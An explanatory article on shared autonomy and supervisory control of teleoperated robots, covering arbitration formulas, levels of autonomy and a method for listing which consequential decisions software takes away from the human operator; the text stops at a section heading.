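# Shared autonomy and the human operator's authority over teleoperated robots

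## What teleoperation, shared autonomy and supervisory control are

Teleoperation is the control of a robot from a distance, where the operator's inputs are meant to determine how the robot moves. People use it where they cannot or should not put their own hands, such as behind the shielding of a nuclear laboratory, inside a patient through a small incision, next to a suspected bomb, or in orbit. Many of these robots also have software that moves the arm by itself to varying degrees, so calling a robot "teleoperated" leaves unclear how much of the task the software does.

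In one example task, an operator watching a video screen has to use a robot arm in another room to put an intact glass vial into a rack. The arm stands at a bench with several vials of something toxic, one of which is cracked. There are roughly four ways to do this task.

In direct teleoperation, the operator moves a hand controller and the robot arm copies its motion. The operator chooses which vial to grasp, the line of approach and when the fingers close. If the operator's hand trembles, the gripper trembles too. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) defines this mode by the absence of any intelligence or autonomy in the system.

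In shared autonomy the operator still holds the controller, but the arm follows a combination of the operator's commands and the software's. The software might infer from the first few centimetres of motion which vial the operator is reaching for and draw the gripper towards it. It might turn the wrist to the right angle while the operator controls everything else. Or it might create a virtual wall that the gripper cannot cross. Niemeyer and colleagues repeat a comparison of such walls to a ruler, which helps a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. Engineers call the rule for combining the two sets of commands arbitration, and its simplest form is a weighted average. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) defines shared autonomy as a division of authority between operator and system.

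In supervisory control, the operator marks a vial on the screen, orders the arm to fetch it, and watches. The software plans the path and closes the fingers. The operator can stop the arm or change the goal if there is time.

In full autonomy, the operator asks only for the bench to be cleared. The software finds the vials and determines which to lift and in what order. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of lecture slides for a robotics textbook, calls such a machine a taskable agent, one that receives a task, carries it out without supervision and returns with information.

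Whether to lift the cracked vial is a consequential decision, meaning a choice between options that differ in serious or irreversible harm. The operator makes that choice under direct teleoperation, and the software makes it under full autonomy. Under supervisory control the operator makes it, provided the screen showed the crack. Under shared autonomy the operator's hand stays on the controller throughout, but the choice of vial may come from the operator, the software or a mixture of both, depending on how strongly the software steers the robot and whether the operator can override it. The name of the mode therefore doesn't establish who has operator authority, which is the actual power to choose, stop or limit what the robot does, as distinct from the title or the feeling of being in control.

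Niemeyer and colleagues point out that real systems often combine parts of all these strategies, and Murphy adds that the mode may shift during a mission. Murphy's slides describe two other common arrangements. In traded control, the operator and the robot take turns. For example, the operator might drive the arm to the bench and then let the robot grasp the object. In guarded motion, the robot protects itself from the unintended consequences of the operator's commands. Murphy also applies "supervisory control" to the whole range from steering an unseen robot by hand to full autonomy. The narrower sense, in which the operator sets goals and monitors while the software carries out the movements, is more useful for working out who decided what.

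### Where the ideas came from

Remote manipulation began as a safety measure. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz, who worked in American nuclear research, built machines that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. The first ones were controlled by on-off switches and, according to Niemeyer and colleagues, were slow and awkward because the operator could feel nothing. Goertz then connected pairs of arms with gears, linkages and cables, which carried the operator's natural hand movements to the far side and transmitted forces back. These mechanical connections kept the operator close to the work, and Goertz went on to electrical links.

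An electrical link can be very long, but a long link adds delay. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed this problem in IEEE Spectrum (1967). An operator who sees each movement late tends to move, wait to see the result, and move again. The operator stays accurate, but the time to finish grows roughly in line with the delay. Ferrell and Sheridan put the average round-trip delay at 2.6 seconds for an arm on the Moon and at least 188 seconds for one on Mars. In a hypothetical task of twenty moves, the operator would spend 52 seconds just waiting for the arm on the Moon and more than an hour for the one on Mars.

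Their remedy was to let the operator command larger pieces of the task at once. A computer beside the arm processes the feedback and makes simple, routine decisions. The operator sets sequences of subgoals, adjusts the machine's settings and makes up for its limited judgement, if necessary by guiding the arm directly. A second computer, on the operator's side, can run a model of the remote arm to preview its movements without delay. If two commands replace the twenty moves, the wait for an arm on Mars falls to about six minutes.

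Ferrell and Sheridan also had a computational reason for keeping a person involved. In one of their examples, an arm has to move a block past a wall and a second block. A brute-force search of the whole problem covers two million states. If the operator first chooses where to put the second block, the problem splits into two searches of 20,000 states each. Faster computers have since made this a much weaker reason for having a person choose the subgoals.

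Shared control came a few years later. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were developing an autonomous control subsystem for low-level interaction in space station operations. In their design, the computer already registered the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and took control actions to suit.

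"Shared autonomy" is nearly twenty years younger. One of its earliest examples is ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 1993. The round-trip delay was six to seven seconds, too long for the operator on the ground to feel forces from the arm. The engineers therefore closed the fast control loop on board, where the robot's own sensors guided work such as turning a shaft. The operator tried out tasks in a simulation that ran without the delay, then sent them up to the robot. Delay forced this arrangement more than distance did. Between 2004 and 2010, the German Aerospace Center ran another arm, outside the International Space Station, over a direct link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and the operator on the ground received force feedback.

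Engineers of the ROTEX period used "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably. Later writers have tried to distinguish them. Hagenow and colleagues report one proposal, in which the human adjusts the level of autonomy in shared control and the system adjusts it in shared autonomy. They expect both terms to remain in use and treat them as synonyms, which seems right, since the literature does not keep them distinct. It is still useful to know who or what adjusts the level of autonomy in a particular robot, whichever term its makers use.

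The newest robot software fits the older categories fairly well. Several large models trained on recordings of human demonstrations accept one instruction in ordinary language and then run without further input, which is supervisory control with a single command. Other recent systems let the operator correct the robot in words, or nudge its planned path, while it moves.

### Ten levels and four functions

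Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulators at different degrees of automation. It is the origin of a ten-level scale that became the standard way to express a level of autonomy, meaning how much of a task the robot decides and does by itself. Other fields, including surgery, later made their own scales. The 1978 scale, in the form that became common, is as follows.

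| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the operator decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries out the recommendation unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
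| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only when its program selects that |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

An operator who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6, so the step between them matters more than its size on the scale suggests. The usefulness of the veto at level 6 depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

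Shared autonomy does not fit this scale well. The middle levels assume that the computer proposes an option and the operator then approves or refuses it. When the software adds its own motion to the operator's many times a second, the operator has no chance to approve or refuse each addition. Hagenow and colleagues cite a placement of shared control somewhere between manual and supervisory control. This is reasonable as a rough location, but it is not enough to predict or explain which vial the gripper will end up holding.

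A more basic difficulty is that the scale gives one number to a task that contains several kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by dividing the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. At the bench, acquiring information means aiming the camera and producing the picture, analysing it means judging which vials are sound, selecting a decision means choosing a vial, and acting on it means moving the arm.

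Two imaginary arms make the point. All the levels in this table are invented.

| Function | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 1 | 1 |
| Analysing it | 10 | 1 |
| Selecting a decision | 1 | 1 |
| Acting | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.25 |

On Arm A, the software judges which vials are intact and shows the operator a diagram of those instead of the video. The operator then chooses one and steers the gripper by hand the whole way. On Arm B, the operator watches the raw video, sees the crack, marks an intact vial and doesn't use a controller after that.

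A visitor to the two control rooms would probably say that Arm A's operator is the one in charge. But if the software has passed the cracked vial as sound, that operator has no means of knowing it. The judgement that mattered was a delegated decision, one that the software makes and that the operator cannot see, judge or change in time. Arm B's operator handed over all of the movement and kept the choice. (Not quite everything that matters, perhaps: a badly planned path could still knock the cracked vial over.)

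Averaging ranks is mathematically unsound, and a single label for a whole robot, such as "level 3" or "semi-autonomous", does much the same thing without showing the calculation. The example also suggests that more automation need not mean less authority for the operator. That authority depends on which function the software has taken over and whether that function includes a consequential decision.

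### How researchers test these systems on people

The research literature is large. Hagenow and colleagues searched three general robotics venues, chosen because they are highly cited, for papers published from 2020 to 2024. They found 405 papers and kept 195, after excluding papers that included surveys, workshop papers and those that mentioned the subject only in passing. Of the 195, 49 deal with assistive robots, 46 with general manipulation and 35 with medical robots. Only three deal with emergency response, so the sample has very little evidence on one of the settings where a wrong movement does the most harm.

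They also sorted the papers by the main benefit to the human. In 43 papers the software reduces the amount of input the person must give, in 31 it saves the person's time, and in ten it lets one person direct several robots. In the remaining 111 it improves the quality of the input, usually by refining an imperfect or coarse command. More than half of the papers therefore have altering the operator's command as their stated purpose, so an altered command is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

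The tests on people are small. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically means that the researchers ran no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was ten. Some of the small studies used experts such as surgeons, who are hard to recruit, and ten surgeons may well be more informative than forty students. The search also left out the main conference on human–robot interaction, where studies probably have more participants. Even so, most experiments lasted less than an hour, which is hardly long enough for an operator to learn when to distrust the software.

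The most common measure was the NASA task load index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt, followed by tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. These are sensible measures of whether assistance helps, but none of them records who chose the vial. A lower workload may still strengthen the operator's position, because it leaves more attention for that choice.

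The IEEE Spectrum article describes a 1960s experiment in which S. G. McCandlish, a master's student at MIT, had operators move a simulated block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. After many hours of practice, they could call on automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The screen went dark while a routine ran unless the operator asked to see it. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but the operators did worse on the part that the software could not do. They had used the help to make the task easier instead of improving their score. When a routine was unreliable, they kept calling up the display to check on it. A count of commands would have missed that checking, the behaviour that bears most directly on authority. Some recent papers study unreliable software, but Hagenow and colleagues still ask for more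 work on it and on how robot and operator inform each other.

Suppose an arm with shared autonomy makes a hundred pick-ups, and the software infers the intended vial correctly in 95 of them (these figures are invented too). In the other five, the operator tries to pull away. One version of the arm always lets the operator override the software, while another never does. Their success rates are 100% and 95%, a difference that could easily be attributed to chance in a study with ten participants, and their completion times would hardly differ. Workload scores might even favour the second arm if its operators gave up struggling. Yet only the first arm let the operator decide which vial to pick up. The second always followed the software's guess, which happened to match the operator's wish 95 times.

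## Listing the decisions that matter and who makes each one

An assessor can't tell from a success rate who chose the vial, and so has to examine the choices directly. The first step is to list the choices in a mission, along with who makes each one and who could still change it. Tracing commands, measuring delay and testing operators take too much work to repeat for every movement a robot makes, so the assessor uses the list to decide where to do them.

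### Splitting a mission into choices

A mission divides into phases, such as approach, grasp and release, and each phase contains points where the robot could go on in more than one way. Oh (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation*, a doctoral thesis, calls these decision points, compares them to forks in a road, and gives software a way to find them. The software holds a separate plan for each object the operator might want. At every moment it adds the plans together, weighting each by the probability that its object is the goal:

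π(a|s) = Σ π(a|s, g) · p(g)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, g is a possible goal, p(g) is the probability that the operator wants g, and the sum runs over all the goals. If the plans point the same way, the sum has one peak and there is nothing to decide. There is a choice about which way the arm goes only when the plans point in different directions, which gives the sum several peaks.

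Oh's 2021 simulation of a robot arm involved two decisions: which way to go around an obstacle and which object to grasp. The trained software stayed close to the operator's commands at both decisions, and steered more strongly alongside the obstacle and during the final grasp. A simulated operator who headed straight for the goal hit the obstacle in 7 of 15 runs without help and in 2 of 15 with it. The experiment had no human participants. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tested a related idea with 20 participants. In that study, the division of control depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the software assigns probability to the possible goals.

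Such software can't write the inventory by itself, because it can miss a decision when it is confident about the operator's goal. Suppose it gives each of two vials a 50% chance of being the goal. The entropy, which measures its uncertainty, is then 1 bit. If it becomes 95% sure that the operator wants the cracked vial, the entropy falls to about 0.29 bits (the percentages are invented). Both vials are still on the bench, and the choice between them matters as much as before. The software also can't detect a choice that involves an option nobody gave it, such as leaving the bench alone. The assessor has to find the decisions by looking at the task, and should include stopping, waiting and doing nothing among the options.

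It also helps to work backwards from each possible harm. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot for drilling holes and fixing brackets on building façades, tested on a laboratory mock-up. The paper divides drilling into three steps: the operator brings the drill near the target, the robot aligns it, and the robot drills. But a hole in the wrong place could also result from a choice outside those steps, such as where somebody put the chalk mark that the robot aims for.

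### Picking out the consequential ones

Most decisions don't matter much. To find the ones that do, the assessor can ask how severe the harm from a wrong choice could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon it would follow.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, provides an established scale for severity. Its top category, catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage and losses of at least $10 million. The next, critical, covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage and losses of at least $1 million. These thresholds suit weapons programmes better than laboratory work. An accident that put two technicians in hospital for a week, with no lasting disability, would rank only as marginal,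 the third of four categories. The standard allows approved alternatives, and an assessor of a smaller robot will probably need one.

How much a decision matters depends on how much its options differ, not on how dangerous the whole task is. If two routes to a bomb carry the same risk, the choice between them doesn't matter, although the choice to send the robot at all may.

Reversibility needs its own entry because a robot can become committed to a choice long before that choice causes harm. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) uses a simulated grid with three bridges, each leading to an isolated corridor. Once the robot has crossed a bridge, it can't go back and try another corridor. The intervention window runs from when the operator can first see the software's choice to when that choice can no longer be undone, so it closes at the crossing, even though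 any loss comes later.

How quickly a mistake could cause harm helps set priorities among the remaining decisions. A robot that takes a wrong turn down an empty corridor may do no harm for minutes, but a gripper that closes too hard on a cracked vial does damage almost at once.

Probability is missing from this list on purpose. The Department of Defense standard states that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult at best to determine, and uses the severity of the possible result and the software's degree of control instead. That seems right for an inventory too, at least at the start, because an assessor who first removes unlikely errors relies on the developer's estimate of how often the software goes wrong.

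### What to record for each choice

For each important decision, the list records who generates the options, who selects one, who triggers the action, who can stop it, and how long they have. Any of these roles may fall to the operator, the software, or a colleague standing beside the robot.

Medical engineers use a similar division. *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), standards guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes autonomy by four functions: monitor, generate, select and execute. It covers the operator's reaction time and ability to detect errors under separate headings. In an inventory of decisions, these belong beside the decision they affect, because an operator may have a minute for one decision and half a second for the next.

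Generating options and selecting one need separate entries because a person can approve a choice without having made it. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024) reviews robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and sets out a scale of autonomy. At level 3, the robot proposes several strategies and the surgeon selects or revises one. At level 4, the robot selects the strategy and the surgeon approves it. A log that recorded only "surgeon approved" would look the same in both cases. People seem to notice the difference. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

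Approval also varies with the person's attention. Shekhar and colleagues give an example with made-up rewards in which a robot recommends a bridge to a human. The recommendation scores about 126 points if the human accepts it 95% of the time and about 40 if the human accepts it 20% of the time. A robot acting alone scores 120, so with these rewards, asking the human scores higher only when the acceptance rate is above roughly 90%. In the model, inattention mostly makes people reject good advice. An inattentive operator might instead approve bad advice, which would be worse for safety and would make the robot look well liked.

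The five entries also guard against relying on summary scores. Chen and colleagues score each task by the share of steps that a person controls. Drilling scores 0.33 because the operator does one step in three, and screw fastening scores 0.66. The operator's additional step in screw fastening is starting and stopping the tool, which counts as much in the score as bringing the drill to its target. Chen and colleagues advise reading the score together with the list of steps.

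An inventory also has to cover the phases in which something has gone wrong. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a review of robotic surgery, proposes recording permission, initiation, veto, handover, supervision, rescue and accountability for each phase of an operation. Nobody has yet validated the framework, but one of its examples is persuasive. A surgeon at the console can sensibly control the camera and several instruments during steady stitching. If the patient starts to bleed heavily, some of those functions may have to pass immediately to the assistant at the bedside, a handover that an inventory based only on operations that go smoothly would miss.

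### Three kinds of authority

An operator can have authority to choose between options, to stop the robot, or to set limits on it in advance, and can easily have one of these without the others.

Suppose the arm at the laboratory bench picks the vials by itself while the operator watches with a hand on a stop button. That operator can stop the arm but can't choose which vial it picks. On another arm, the operator marks a vial and can't stop the arm after that. A third operator draws a boundary around the cracked vial in the afternoon, and the arm clears the rest of the bench overnight. The third operator neither picks the vials nor watches the arm, yet may well be better protected against the one serious accident than the first, who might have a third of a second to press the button.

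Limits set in advance are easy to undervalue because they don't show up in the operator's hand movements. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that users should be able to constrain what an agent may choose without specifying each action, and that greater autonomy doesn't remove the agent's need to respect those limits. When the software acts too fast for anyone to intervene, such limits may be the only effective way for the operator to exercise authority over it.

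The limits can also restrict the operator. On Chen and colleagues' robot, squeezing a grip button replaces the software's command with the operator's own. The same safety filter then checks the operator's command and can trim it, reject it, stop the arm or make it retract. Limits on force and workspace take priority over the operator's commands, and the emergency stop takes priority over everything. So the operator can take over the movement but cannot push harder than the limit allows. If someone else set that limit, the operator has authority to choose and to stop, but no authority over the limits.

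Mobile robots raise the same problem when software judges which ground is passable. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) notes that a teleoperated ground robot may override an operator's reasonable commands. The operator can always stop the robot, but that doesn't help if they need to cross ground the software has ruled out.

### A test for delegated decisions

With the entries filled in, the assessor can test each row. A decision is delegated if the software selects between options with different consequences and at least one of these is true:

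- the operator does not see the choice;
- the operator has too little time to act on it;
- the operator has no effective means of changing it.

The test draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which gives four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The robot and its interface largely determine whether the operator meets the first two. The other two depend on the operator, who may be too tired or unwilling to use a choice the robot leaves open, which is a serious problem but a separate one from delegation.

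An operator who is shown a choice must also be able to judge it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), this requires knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The operator of Arm A, who had a diagram of the vials instead of the video, could see the software's selection but not judge it.

Decisions approved in advance are harder to assign. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) describes orthopaedic operations in which the surgeon can validate a plan beforehand and register the patient's anatomy, after which the robot mills the bone under supervision. The surgeon has not delegated the decision about what shape to cut, because there was time to judge and alter it, even if nobody could correct a single stroke of the cutter. But the approval covers only the facts the surgeon had at the time. At level 4 of the scale for surgical robots,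 the robot can make minor updates to its plan during the procedure. Each kind of update is a new choice and needs its own row.

A default that the operator accepts unchanged is also not delegated, provided the operator saw it, could judge it and had time to change it. A default that operators don't know about, such as one three menus deep, is delegated. This rule may seem too generous, because operators might accept a default they can see without thinking about it. If they have accepted the same default on 200 missions out of 200 (an invented figure), you can't tell from the record whether they judged it right every time or never looked. A trial with a deliberately wrong default could show which.

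When the operator can't override a safety stop, the software chooses from live sensor readings whether the robot continues or stops. If stopping is harmless, the choice doesn't matter and the test doesn't apply. If the robot is holding an artery closed or blocking the only exit, stopping has consequences and the decision is delegated to the software. The test only identifies who decides, and people can have excellent reasons for giving a decision to software that reacts in milliseconds.

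An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in one place with the elbow in many positions, and the software picks one of them many times a second, unseen. Under the test, this low-level joint control doesn't count as a decision, because the elbow positions all lead to the same result. It would count if a glass flask stood where the elbow might swing, because the results could then differ. The test depends on a movement's consequences, regardless of its size.

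### A robot sent to a suspicious bag

In this example, an operator sends a robot across a station concourse to a suspicious bag, one of two beside a bench. The robot has to pull the bag clear of the bench and aim a disruptor, a device that breaks up a bomb before it can go off. The robot and everything in the table are invented, and real bomb-disposal robots may divide the work quite differently.

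| Choice | Who generates the options | Who selects | Who triggers | Who can stop or change it, and how long they have | Delegated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Software | Operator, on a map | Operator | Operator, 60 seconds | No |
| Stopping distance | Software | Software, with the figure on screen | Software | Operator, 8 seconds, by entering another figure | No |
| Target object | Software | Software, from a scan | Software | Nobody: the screen shows only the chosen bag | Yes: unseen |
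| Grip point | Software | Software, with a mark on the video | Software | Operator, 0.3 seconds before the gripper closes | Yes: too little time |
| Aim | Software | Software, with a mark on the video | Software | Operator has 20 seconds but no control that moves the aim | Yes: no means |
| Firing | Operator: fire or hold | Operator | Operator | Operator, until the button goes down | No |

A mission log would correctly record that a human fired the disruptor. The operator also makes a real decision, because they can hold fire if a child runs onto the concourse, and no choice by the software can prevent that.

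Suppose a bomb-disposal robot's disruptor could hit either of two bags at any of three points. That makes six possible shots, and the seventh option is to hold fire. The software selects one shot before the operator acts, so the operator decides only whether and when to fire it. If the software has selected the wrong bag, even a careful, attentive and well-trained operator will fire into it.

The human trigger is only a partial safeguard here. Where a mishap could be catastrophic, the Department of Defense standard normally requires an analysis of the code itself for software that acts without any chance of intervention. It requires less scrutiny of software that needs a person or another controller to complete its command. However, the standard's description of this second category assumes redundant sources of safety information. This operator has only the picture that the software selected,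 so the trigger alone is unlikely to qualify the software for less scrutiny.

The operator could make the three delegated decisions without driving the arm by hand. The screen could show both bags with their scan results and let the operator choose one, the gripper could pause for ten seconds before closing, and the operator could drag the aiming mark. The software would still scan, grip and aim, so its share of the movement would stay the same.

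### The objection that every tool embeds decisions

A sceptic might object that this argument applies to every tool, since designers always make some decisions that the user doesn't. The designer of a power drill fixed its maximum torque, just as the builder of the disruptor fixed how hard it hits. If the operator of the bag robot lacks authority because engineers made choices earlier, then so does anyone who has used a drill.

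The distinction depends on when the choice is made and from what facts. The drill's torque limit was set before the job began, so the user could learn it and plan around it. The program selects a bag during the task, from facts about this concourse that the operator has not judged. This holds even though engineers finished the program months ago, because they didn't know where the bags would be. Marano and colleagues draw a related distinction between automation, which carries out a defined function by encoded rules, and autonomy, which perceives, decides and acts across a domain.

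The distinction isn't perfectly clear. A fuse also responds during the task to a fact that nobody has judged, yet it sounds odd to say that a fuse decides anything. In most circuits this doesn't matter, because nothing serious happens when the fuse blows. But if the circuit powers a ventilator, an assessor would want the fuse in the inventory, whether or not "decides" is the right word.

Rules that the operator sets are harder cases. Suppose the operator orders the robot to halt if a person comes within five metres. The operator exercises authority by judging that kind of situation in advance and choosing the response. The software still has to judge whether a shape behind a pillar is a person. If a mistake there could kill someone, that recognition step needs its own row.

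## Tracing the operator's command through the software

To fill in an inventory like the one for the bag robot, an assessor has to know what the software does with the operator's hand movements. The most direct way to find out is to follow one command from the controller to the motors and note every place where something could change it.

Suppose the operator at the laboratory bench pushes a joystick to the right, towards an intact vial, while the software is steering towards the cracked one on the left. The software first translates the push into a motion. It may then stop that motion at a virtual wall, use it to infer which vial the operator wants, combine it with a motion of its own, and check the result for safety. On some newer robots, a learned model does one or more of these steps. Few robots have every step and the order varies, so the assessor needs a diagram of the steps in the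 particular robot.

### Turning a push into a motion

In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, participants moved a gripper with an Xbox controller, using the right stick for horizontal movement and the left stick for vertical movement. The software multiplied each stick's deflection by a fixed gain to get a velocity. It then added up the velocities over time to get a desired position, which served as the operator's "command".

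This mapping can limit the operator's authority before any sharing of control begins, because the operator can't command a movement that the controller has no input for. The experimenters limited the controller to position, so nobody could turn the wrist, and after each pick the robot put the item away by itself.

Filters may also smooth out tremor, ignore tiny deflections and cap the speed. These changes mostly serve the operator, since a steady gripper is closer to what the operator meant than a shaking one. But a filter that averages over, say, half a second also makes a sudden pull away from danger more gradual.

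### Walls, guides and safety filters

Engineers call software walls and guides "virtual fixtures". A wall removes the part of a command that points into a forbidden region and keeps the rest. If the operator drives the gripper into a wall at 45 degrees, the gripper slides along it at 71% of the commanded speed. A guide adds a pull towards a path or target, often like that of a spring. In an invented example, a guide with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pulls with 10 newtons when the gripper is 5 cm off the path, and a guide with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre pulls with 100 newtons. An operator could probably overcome the first pull but not the second.

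Who placed the fixture also matters. If the operator drew the wall around the cracked vial, it enforces the operator's own limit, but if the software placed it from a camera image, an error of a few centimetres could put the intact vial out of reach.

A safety filter usually comes last. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes one kind, which replaces the operator's command only if it calculates that the command would lead to an unsafe state. The operator then has full control nearly all the time but may have none in an emergency. This can be sensible, but it makes the definition of "unsafe" one of the robot's most important settings.

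The software for the Xbox-controlled arm applies its limits within the main calculation. It considers only motions that keep the gripper above a minimum height, at least a minimum distance from obstacles and within a speed limit. The operator can't override these limits by pushing harder, even when the software otherwise gives the operator's command full weight.

### Blending two commands

The standard formula for combining the operator's command with the software's comes from Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*:

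a_output = α·a_robot + (1−α)·a_user

Here a_user is the operator's command, a_robot is the software's command, and α is the arbitration weight, which sets the software's share of the final command. The robot receives the operator's command unchanged at α = 0 and the software's at α = 1. The table shows the result when the two commands have equal magnitude.

| α | Commands at right angles: turn away from the operator's direction | Commands at right angles: speed | Opposite commands |
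|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18° | 79% | Operator's way at 50% speed |
| 0.5 | 45° | 71% | Standstill |
| 0.75 | 72° | 79% | Against the operator at 50% speed |
| 0.8 | 76° | 82% | Against the operator at 60% speed |

The tangent of the turn angle is α/(1−α). When the two commands are opposite, the speed is 1−2α, which is negative when α is above 0.5. The operator can reverse the motion only when α is below 0.5. At α = 0.8, the gripper keeps moving towards the cracked vial at 60% speed while the operator holds the stick hard in the opposite direction.

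The threshold of 0.5 applies only when the operator and the software command equal speeds. If the software commands half the speed of the operator's full push, the operator can reverse the robot's motion up to α = 0.67. If the software can command twice the operator's top speed, the threshold drops to 0.33. An assessor therefore needs to know α and the speed limits for both the operator and the software.

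Averaging the operator's and the software's commands can also produce a motion that matches neither. Suppose a flask stands straight ahead of the gripper, the operator steers 45 degrees to the right of it, and the software steers 45 degrees to the left. An equal blend drives the gripper straight into the flask. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that two of their blending rules could run objects into obstacles this way.

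Another problem is that most systems use one α for everything. Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, describe a conventional rule that raises α as the gripper nears its goal:

α = 1 − erf(d/D)

D is the distance at the start, d is the distance still to go, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. α is 0.16 at the start, 0.48 halfway and 0.89 with a tenth of the distance left. Soon after halfway, an operator who changes their mind can no longer reverse the gripper with a command as strong as the software's. The same α governs the wrist, so an operator still adjusting the position also loses control of the grasp angle.

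Bowman and Zhang calculated a separate α for each direction of movement and rotation, based partly on how much the operator's command differed from the software's in that direction. Ten volunteers used both rules to pick up kitchen utensils, with 90 runs for each rule. With separate α values, the robot moved in the operator's direction more often and trials were quicker. The success rate was also higher, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Zhou and colleagues' newer system still uses a single α for all movement and rotation, with a separate rule only for the gripper.

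### Inferring what the operator wants

To steer towards a vial, the software has to infer which vial the operator wants. Many systems do this by Bayesian updating, which begins with a probability for each candidate and revises it as evidence arrives. Engineers call the revised probability a belief.

At the bench, the two candidate vials each start with a probability of 0.5. The operator first swings left to get around a bottle. If that movement is four times as likely when someone is reaching for the left vial as when they are reaching for the right one, the odds become 0.5 × 4 to 0.5 × 1, or 4 to 1, and the probability of the left vial rises to 0.8.

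The simplest confidence-based rule sets α equal to that belief. The operator has now passed the bottle and pushes right towards the intact vial, but with α at 0.8, the gripper moves left at 60% speed.

What happens next depends on whether the software takes its evidence from the joystick or from the movement of the gripper, a detail that is easy to overlook in a specification. If it uses the joystick, each push to the right counts 4 to 1 for the vial on the right. The first push returns the belief to 0.5 and stops the arm, and the second reverses the arm's direction. If it uses the gripper, it counts the leftward movement it is itself causing as evidence for the cracked vial. The belief in that vial rises to 0.94 and then 0.98, and α rises with it. Pushing the joystick will then not correct the wrong guess, and the operator needs a separate override.

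Joystick evidence doesn't remove the problem entirely. Unless the designers have capped the belief, each observation in favour of the left vial has to be offset by an equally strong one the other way. After ten such observations, the operator needs ten opposing ones just to get back to even odds.

The paper on the Xbox-controlled arm describes its motion evidence as the operator's directional input in one place and as the arm's motion in another, so an assessor would have to ask which is right. The system also uses an eye tracker, and counts a gaze that stays fairly still for at least 100 milliseconds as evidence of a goal. Gaze has the advantage that the robot can't move the operator's eyes off course, but if an operator keeps looking at a cracked vial because it is dangerous, the system may count that as evidence that they want it.

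Researchers recognized early that a confident mistake by the software could cause problems. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012) describes an experiment in which eight students used their own arm movements to make a robot reach for the farther of two objects. In some trials, the software steered for whichever object was nearer, and its confidence rose as the arm got closer to that object, so a person who reached past the near object made the software more confident in the wrong one. The experiment compared a timid rule, in which α levelled off before the software took over, with an aggressive rule, in which the software took over once its confidence passed a minimum.

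The aggressive rule was faster for every participant when the task was hard and the software was right. When the software was wrong, the timid rule was significantly better, and combining wrong software with the aggressive rule gave the worst results. Some participants said that after seeing a mistake they no longer trusted the aggressive rule, and that they could not tell from the robot's motion whether the software was right.

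Shervin Javdani and colleagues developed a different approach, hindsight optimisation, which they presented in 2015 and published in a fuller version in 2018. It does not average two motions. The software treats the operator's goal as a hidden fact, uses the operator's input as evidence about it, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin Σ b(g) · Q(a, g)

b(g) is the belief in goal g, and Q(a, g) is the cost of taking action a and then finishing the task if g is the true goal. The method calculates as if the goal will become known after the next step, which explains the name. It can help before the goal is clear. If both vials stand at the far end of the bench, moving forward reduces the cost for either of them.

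Where the paths to the vials separate, the same calculation can be abrupt. If cost is simply distance, a belief of 0.51 in the left vial is enough to send the arm all the way left. Designers can soften this by adding a cost for departing from the operator's command. Such a system may have no α to inspect, so an assessor should ask for the size of that cost instead. Oh and colleagues list the 2018 work among studies in which some users preferred to keep control even though they took longer.

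### How the 2026 systems set the software's share

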